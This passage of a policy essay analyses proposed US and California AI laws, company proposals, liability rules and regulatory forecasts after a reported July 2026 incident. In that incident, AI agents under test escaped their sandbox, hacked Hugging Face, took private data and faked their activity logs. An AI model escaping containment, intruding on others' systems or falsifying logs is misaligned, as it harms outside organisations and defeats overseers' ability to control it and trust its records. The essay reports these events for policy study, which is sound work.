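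A power to block releases would not have stopped a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The duty of care is more relevant, but a company could argue that a model it uses only for research is not a product. Even if the duty covered such models, a court would have to decide what careful design requires when the sandbox failed because of flaws nobody knew about. Parts of this proposal are also older than the escape, since Thune and Klobuchar were building on an AI bill that had passed out of committee in the previous Congress.

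On September 16 a coalition led by consumer and AI safety groups asked the Senate for binding government safety standards and for independent audits of models before companies deploy them, even internally (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). It also asked that states remain free to pass stricter rules than Congress does. An audit before internal deployment would address the risk shown by the July escape better than a review before public release would. But the agents escaped during a test, and auditors would also have to test models, so an audit could carry the same risk.

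### What OpenAI asked for

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. Under the proposal, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. They would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development to keep models from bypassing the developer's own controls.

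The definition fits the July breach well, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and took private data. It fits some of OpenAI's other incidents less well. The agents that took over a German wiki in May stole nothing, so a developer could argue that it did not have to monitor for such conduct. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI welcomed the request anyway, because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to many policymakers. SB 53's reports on internal use already reflect that idea, but the law does not require monitoring.

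OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told the same reporter that such costs could protect established companies from competitors. OpenAI had itself argued in 2025 that small companies could not absorb the costs of state regulation. SB 53 currently imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the objection is strongest if California extends the new duties to smaller developers.

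The request reached Sacramento ten days before the legislative session ended, and it was doubtful that legislators could act in time. Any amendment that missed the deadline would have to wait until 2027. OpenAI also supported four other California bills, which covered independent evaluation, standards for auditors, biological threats and children's use of chatbots. Newsom signed two of them in early September.

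OpenAI then asked Congress for a national law. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists its requests, including common testing methods, monitoring for misalignment (behavior that departs from what the developer intended) and tests that a model must pass before deployment. OpenAI also proposed that developers give prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls. This would cover more than its August proposal because the controls could be the developer's own. On a plain reading, the rule would have required a notice as early as May, when an agent reached the internet without permission.

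Lorica recounts that OpenAI cut off live internet access during training, added several layers of isolation and used its strongest models to test them. In September an internal model nonetheless exploited a badly configured network to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused some training. Lorica is generally wary of new AI regulation but considers security requirements for training the least controversial of the current proposals, and would support mandatory monitoring and incident reports for internal models.

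### Plans to slow the most advanced work

Other company proposals concern the speed of development more than the security of tests. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his plan a company whose new model was much stronger than the last would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

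The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Lorica doubts that anyone can ban or pause this without a clearer definition. A coding agent might tidy up the software that trains the next model, or run experiments and choose the best results, and it is hard to say which should count. Amodei's narrower rule would still need a test for when a model is "much stronger". Lorica finds it reasonable to delay briefly for safety tests and to evaluate a model before it helps develop its successor, but asks who would set the criteria. Lorica is less convinced by proposals that a model first spend three to nine months in public use, because this may not reveal what the model would do with access to a laboratory's own research tools.

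On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, raising each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

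The delay and limit in the two plans would have done little about the July escape. The agents in that test were hacking, not building a new model, and some of them used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. A limit on ability would have kept all of those agents out of the test only if it was low enough to exclude that public model. Amodei's evaluators could have helped, but the FRONTIER Act had already proposed something similar.

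David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Companies that write their own rules tend to favor duties they can already meet, and Anthropic had given METR's evaluators access before Amodei proposed making such access compulsory. The charge is less persuasive against the waiting period, which would burden the companies with the strongest models most.

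### Liability and state investigations

The fines in the federal bills would go to the government, so Hugging Face would still have to sue under existing law to recover its losses. Strict liability would make that easier, because Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed strict liability two years before the escape in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil would treat the training and use of the most advanced models as abnormally dangerous, like blasting.

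Weil also wants courts to award extra damages when a modest accident could easily have been a catastrophe, since no company could pay for the catastrophe itself. If one escape in 10,000 would do $100 billion of damage that the developer could never pay, then on this reasoning the developer should pay about $10 million in extra damages for each smaller escape. This would give companies a reason to prevent incidents like the one in July, but a court would have very little evidence for a figure like one in 10,000.

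Lorica raises two other difficulties. When an AI product does harm, it can be hard to tell whether the model was faulty or the company using it made a mistake. This hardly applies when a model escapes from its developer's own test, because no other company has deployed it. Setting premiums is a harder problem, because insurers have almost no record of past losses. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) makes the narrower complaint that legal protections written for makers of conventional weapons can shield AI companies when models they supply to the military fail. It proposes official hazard levels, modeled on those for nuclear sites and biology laboratories, which would give courts a clearer standard for judging a developer.

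Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, nobody could sue a licensed evaluator over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed unless willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity would probably attract more firms to a new and risky business, but it would also remove one of their reasons to be thorough.

State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI too. The FRONTIER Act would let states keep enforcing general laws that do not single out AI developers. Attorneys general could also choose to receive the incident reports that companies send to the Commerce Department and sue companies that broke the reporting rules.

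### Where the proposals stood in December

| Proposal | When it appeared | Would it have applied to the July escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | September 2025 | Probably not to the research model |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft in June 2026, introduced in July, revised in November | Yes, at least the reporting duty |
| Kill switch and shutdown orders | July 2026, with a precedent in SB 1047 | Yes, but too late to prevent the breach |
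| Monitoring under SB 53 | August 2026, in response | Yes |
| Senate duty of care and power to block releases | September 2026, building on an earlier bill | The duty perhaps, the power to block releases no |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline in November 2026, partly in response | Probably, depending on the final wording |
| Amodei's waiting period | November 2026 | No |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | November 2026 | Probably not |

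Besides the problems with their wording, none of the bills had enough support to advance in Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In September President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that companies could regulate themselves and that a halt would make the country lose its lead over China. Some Democrats and safety advocates also disliked the FRONTIER Act because of its preemption clause. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

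The House had referred the bill to two committees, and four of its six sponsors sat on one of them (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). But control of Congress changes in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. Returning sponsors can reintroduce the same text. Before the election, Lieu had privately suggested creating a bipartisan committee on AI if Democrats won the House, and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expected a national law early in the new Congress. Trump will still be president and could veto such a law.

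## How far the next rules can be forecast

The histories of steamboats, cars and radiation limits suggest that governments don't regulate dangers in proportion to their size, so a forecaster probably needs to study Congress as well as how dangerous frontier models are. Those cases are famous and may not be typical. Researchers have also compared risk and regulation across dozens or hundreds of risks at once.

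### Risk and regulation in larger samples

In 1986 Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked 75 of its professionals to compare 31 environmental problems by how much cancer, other illness, ecological damage and lesser harm, such as haze, each one caused. EPA published the results in *Unfinished Business* (1987). According to *Comparative Risk*, an encyclopedia article, the professionals concluded that the agency's priorities matched public opinion more closely than their own estimates of risk. They rated indoor air pollution and global warming as relatively serious and hazardous waste sites as relatively minor, while polls showed that the public ranked them the other way round.

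Some mismatch is to be expected, since a problem may look small only because the agency already controls it. The professionals acknowledged this, but it cannot explain why serious problems got little attention. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, blames detailed instructions in statutes, political and public pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data.

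The cost of saving lives varies just as widely. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published economic analyses of 587 ways to prevent early death in the United States and calculated the net cost of each per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, but $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for toxin control. The comparison is a little unfair because toxin control may also protect wildlife. The sample also includes measures that nobody adopted, so it is better evidence of how much the options varied than of how governments chose among them.

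Hammitt, Wiener and three colleagues (2005) came closest to Geddes's remedy for biased case selection. For *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, they gathered 403 lists of risks from 252 sources, mostly academic. After they removed duplicates and entries that were hardly risks, such as a friend not liking a gift, 2,878 remained. They drew 100 at random and scored each one for every year from 1970 to 2004: +1 if Europe had the stricter rules, −1 if the United States did, and 0 for a tie.

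The average difference in strictness over all 100 risks was close to zero, so a forecaster who assumed that Europe is always stricter would have done badly. For 33 risks, the two sides tied in every year, including 12 for which the researchers found no rules. For the other 67, one side was stricter at some point. Europeans and Americans face many of the same dangers, so something besides the danger must often determine how strict the rules are. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014), a summary of the book that grew out of this research, describes precaution as occasional and selective on both sides.

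Hammitt and colleagues did not weigh the risks by size, so they could not test directly whether bigger dangers get stricter rules. They also compared laws as written and ignored enforcement. Still, given their results and the EPA's ranking, a better estimate of the danger from AI models would probably not be enough to forecast the rules.

### The earlier cases side by side

For each historical case, the table compares an early expectation with the rule that lasted. Times in the final column start from the first serious warning or proposal.

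| Case and early expectation | Which harm? | Whom does it bind? | What instrument? | How strict? | When? | Years to a lasting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, proposals from 1817 | Right | Right | Partly right | Wrong | No forecast | 35 (1817–1852) |
| Road vehicles, Parliament in 1865 | Wrong | Partly right | Partly right | Wrong | No forecast | 39 (1865–1904) |
| Medicines, Copeland's bill of 1933 | Partly right | Right | Right | Wrong | No forecast | 5 (1933–1938) |
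| Nuclear weapons, the plan of 1946 | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 24 (1946–1970) |
| Recombinant DNA, Congress in 1977 | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 2 (1974–1976) |
| Ozone, forecasts of 1974–75 | Right | Right | Right | Partly right | Partly right | 13 (1974–1987) |
| Nanotechnology, Drexler in 1986 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No forecast | 6 for particles (2003–2009), none for machines |

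People were best at predicting the harm, which they identified correctly in four of the seven cases, and whom the rule would bind, which only the nanotechnology forecast got completely wrong. They were worst at predicting how strict the rule would be. In five cases they expected, or began with, something stricter than the rule that lasted. For medicines, the rule that lasted was stricter. AI has so far followed the majority, since California's disclosure law requires much less than the federal license that Sam Altman had wanted.

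Seven cases can't prove much, especially since they are famous cases rather than a random sample. Even in a random sample, correctly forecasting the harm in four cases out of seven would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 18 to 90 percent. If forecasters were fully right about how strict the rules would be a third of the time, there would still be a 6 percent chance of seeing no successes in seven cases.

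The table's entries are also judgments. Someone who counted the weak Act of 1838 as the lasting steamboat rule would get 21 years instead of 35. Hammitt and colleagues had two people score each risk independently and then settle their differences, but the table's entries were not checked this way.

### Scoring forecasts of AI law

A fairer test is to collect forecasts that people made with explicit probabilities and compare them with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a bill a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 if it passes and 0.49 if it fails. If she gives ten bills 70 percent each and seven pass, her probabilities match the overall pass rate but do not distinguish the bills that passed from those that failed.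 Her average score is 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50 percent every time.

Few forecasts of AI law have both a stated probability and a known outcome. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* asked whether a federal statute regulating AI systems or their development would become law before 2026. The law had to create binding requirements, so research funding and executive orders did not count. No such law passed. The crowd's forecast in May 2025 was about 4 percent, inferred from the changes listed in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. That was a harder test than its last forecast of 1 percent, made when there was almost no time left for a law to pass.

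Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, asked whether the Senate would pass a moratorium on state AI rules as part of the 2025 budget bill. Its forecasters put the chance at 3 percent, and senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were much more optimistic about federal regulation. In *When will a national law be in force in the US*, they gave a 34 percent chance to a law or lasting executive order requiring safety evaluations or licenses before 2026. Very few people traded in this market, and its prices were inconsistent. They implied a 69 percent chance of a law before 2029 but only a 66 percent chance of one before 2030, although a law before 2029 is also a law before 2030.

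| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, May 2025 | 4% | No | 0.0016 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, final | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Good Judgment Open | 3% | No | 0.0009 |
| Manifold | 34% | No | 0.1156 |

Three of these scores are excellent, but all four outcomes were "no", so anyone who assumed that Congress would not act would have scored a perfect zero. The record suggests that crowds can recognize a few months ahead that Congress will not act, but it contains no evidence that they can predict what a law will require once Congress starts legislating.

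The more relevant forecasts are still open. In July 2026, 820 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave a 21 percent chance to a new federal safety requirement during 2026. According to Manifold's copy of the question, which has the same title, a duty to report incidents would count as such a requirement. Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024* (2025) covers a longer period. In November 2025, before the escape and the midterm elections, forecasters there gave a 25 percent chance to a federal requirement for safety checks on AI models before January 20, 2029.

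Published predictions without probabilities are harder to score. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* reviews its own prediction that President Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. It counts the first half as correct because Trump signed an order in December 2025, but that order did not ban state laws. It told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Forecasters who score their own predictions are tempted to overlook such differences.

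Expert surveys often ask something other than which rules will pass. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 specialists which legal measures would reduce the danger. When experts do forecast policy, they can be very uncertain. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, with a 90 percent interval of 11 to 61 percent. Who builds it matters for containment because a rule written for companies might not bind a government laboratory.

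People who are good at predicting AI progress may be no better than others at predicting law. At a 2023 workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, one group wrote a story about how a lasting pause in AI development might happen. In the story, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, close to its actual release that August. In 2026, terrorists use a similar model to blackmail politicians, and the United States leads the world toward a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. The actual shock of 2026 was an escape from a test, which by December had led to a set of bills and some voluntary promises. The group meant to illustrate a possible future rather than predict one, but a reader who trusted the story's politics because its date for GPT-5 was right would have been badly misled.

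### Three federal rules through 2028

The November elections changed the odds of a federal law. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reported the next day that Democrats had won both chambers. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thought they might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so with 56 seats the Democrats would need four Republican votes. Hashim expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, in the first few months of 2027. He gives no probability, but the date makes the forecast easy to check.

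The president is the larger obstacle. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that the administration prefers light regulation and could veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which by Hashim's figures would require votes from 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim replies that the defeat may make Trump more willing to sign a bill.

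Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that each of three federal rules will be in force by the end of 2028. The first would make developers report escapes that harm nobody. The second would require outside testing before a developer uses a model internally. The third would set a technical standard for isolating models under test. For each rule, Congress must pass a frontier AI law, the president must sign it (or Congress must override a veto), the law must contain the rule, and the rule must take effect in time. The probabilities below are illustrative guesses, and each rule's overall chance is the product of the probabilities of its four steps.

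| Step | Reporting harmless escapes | Outside testing before internal use | Technical isolation standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress passes a frontier AI law | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The president signs it, or Congress overrides him | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The law contains the rule | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The rule takes effect by the end of 2028 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Result** | **22%** | **6%** | **2%** |

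The first two steps are the same for all three rules. The third reflects the bills pending in December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a draft of the SAFE AI Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, a new bill from Senator Adam Schiff of California. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Reporting gets the highest number because it is a familiar duty that OpenAI itself has asked for.

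The fourth step depends heavily on deadlines. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in June 2027, developers would have to comply in December 2028, but if he signed it in August they would have until February 2029. A reporting duty could start sooner, since the FRONTIER Act's July text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to set up a channel for reports. An isolation standard would probably take longest, because an agency would have to write it after the law passed.

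Changing the assumptions about Congress and the president moves all three probabilities in the same direction. If Congress is 85 percent likely to pass a law and the president 80 percent likely to sign it, the probabilities rise to 49, 14 and 4 percent. If those chances are 40 and 25 percent, the probabilities fall to 7, 2 and 1 percent. Their order stays the same, and reporting remains 12 times as likely as an isolation standard, so a forecaster who is quite unsure about Congress can still have good reason to rank the rules.

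Other changes mainly affect one rule each. If the delay before outside testing were six months instead of 18, the testing rule's chance of taking effect in time might be 0.9, which would raise its overall chance from 6 to 11 percent. If engineers had a finished isolation standard that Congress could adopt by reference, as states adopted the boiler code, the isolation rule's chance might rise from 2 to 5 percent. A president could also bypass Congress with an executive order, as Biden did in 2023. Adding an independent 10 percent chance of an order on reporting would raise the reporting rule's chance from 22 to 29 percent.

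The steps depend on one another. Trump may be more willing to sign a bill that only requires reports than one that requires tests before internal use. If the chance that he signs a testing bill or Congress overrides his veto is 30 percent instead of 50, the chance of an outside testing requirement falls to about 4 percent.

Anyone can score these forecasts in January 2029. If none of the three rules is in force, the average Brier score will be about 0.02. If only the reporting rule is in force, the average will be about 0.20. That would look poor, but it would not prove the forecast unreasonable, because events with a 22 percent chance happen fairly often.

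### Whether AI moves too fast for old delays to apply

The objection that the history of boilers is useless here because AI develops in months is right about long delays, since the forecast depends more on the starting point than on the history. The median delay in the historical table is 13 years. That would put a lasting AI rule in 2036 if counted from the 2023 letter that called for a pause, or in 2015 if counted from Yudkowsky's confinement experiments in 2002.

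The time from a focusing event to a law is a better guide. It ranged from 33 days, for the 1852 steamboat law, to eight years, after the *Helen McGregor* disaster, when Congress had no bill ready. Several AI bills are ready now. If one took eight months to become law, as the 1938 drug law did, it would pass in March 2027, which fits Hashim's forecast. But the escape injured nobody, unlike the steamboat disasters and the poisoned medicine, which killed people.

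So far, the continued release of new AI models has not sped up Congress or won the Senate's negotiators more votes. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Six days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the election as essentially gone. By September 29, the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In the House, 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

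Voluntary commitments have moved much faster. In September six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with the White House that set no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that in early December they agreed to hire outside auditors and publish a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. They also promised minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies can still withdraw. These internal standards could become the basis for a federal isolation standard, much as developers' safety frameworks did for SB 53.

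The speed of AI development affects whether a rule still fits when it takes effect. Hashim and colleagues call the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act applies a very long wait. A company that trained a new model every three months would train six in that time. A rule that named particular test methods could be out of date by then, while a duty to report escapes probably would not be.

### What a laboratory can prepare

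A laboratory can start keeping good incident records before it knows which bill will pass. For each escape or near miss, staff could write down when someone first noticed it, which model was involved and whether the public could already use it, what the test was meant to provoke, which outside systems the model reached, and what harm it did. Reporting duties in California and Europe already depend on some of these facts, and those in the federal bills would too. A shared record might also have alerted OpenAI's security leaders to the signs from May before the break-in.

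Logs are useful under almost any rule, including ordinary negligence law, but they have to be trustworthy. Agents in the July escape faked parts of their activity logs, so a laboratory should keep a copy where the model cannot change it. It should also keep logs for longer than seems necessary. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident 70 days after the first sign of trouble, and by then a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the records of how the incident began.

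A developer might be tempted to write less down, because an injured company's lawyers could use good records to show that staff ignored a warning. But the same records could show that the developer took reasonable care. The SAFE AI Act would also leave developers less to gain from hiding carelessness, because it would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders.

Preparing for outside access is also worthwhile, as long as the arrangements don't depend on one kind of evaluator. The evaluators would be government staff under the SAFE AI Act and independent organizations under the other two bills. Both kinds of evaluator would need secure accounts, a place to work, confidentiality terms and someone at the company who can answer questions. If setting this up takes three months and outside testing becomes compulsory, a laboratory that hasn't prepared could have to delay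 using a finished model for that long.

Suppose a developer can build a reporting system now for $2 million, or in a hurry after a law passes for $5 million. Building early saves money on average if the chance of needing the system is above 40 percent. A 22 percent chance of a federal rule would not be enough by itself, but a large developer needs most of the system anyway to comply with state and European reporting laws.

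Preparing for the details of one bill could be wasteful. Reporting software built around the FRONTIER Act's definitions might need rebuilding if the SAFE AI Act passed instead, and a long contract with an evaluator would lose much of its value if the government did the testing itself. The least worthwhile investment is rebuilding sandboxes to match a guess at a federal standard. Suppose it costs $20 million now and would save $30 million later if the standard arrived by 2028 and matched the guess. With a 2 percent chance of the standard arriving by then and a 25 percent chance of guessing right, the expected saving is $150,000. A laboratory may still have good reason to spend the $20 million if the new sandboxes would stop an escape, but it should design them for that purpose rather than to fit an unwritten law.
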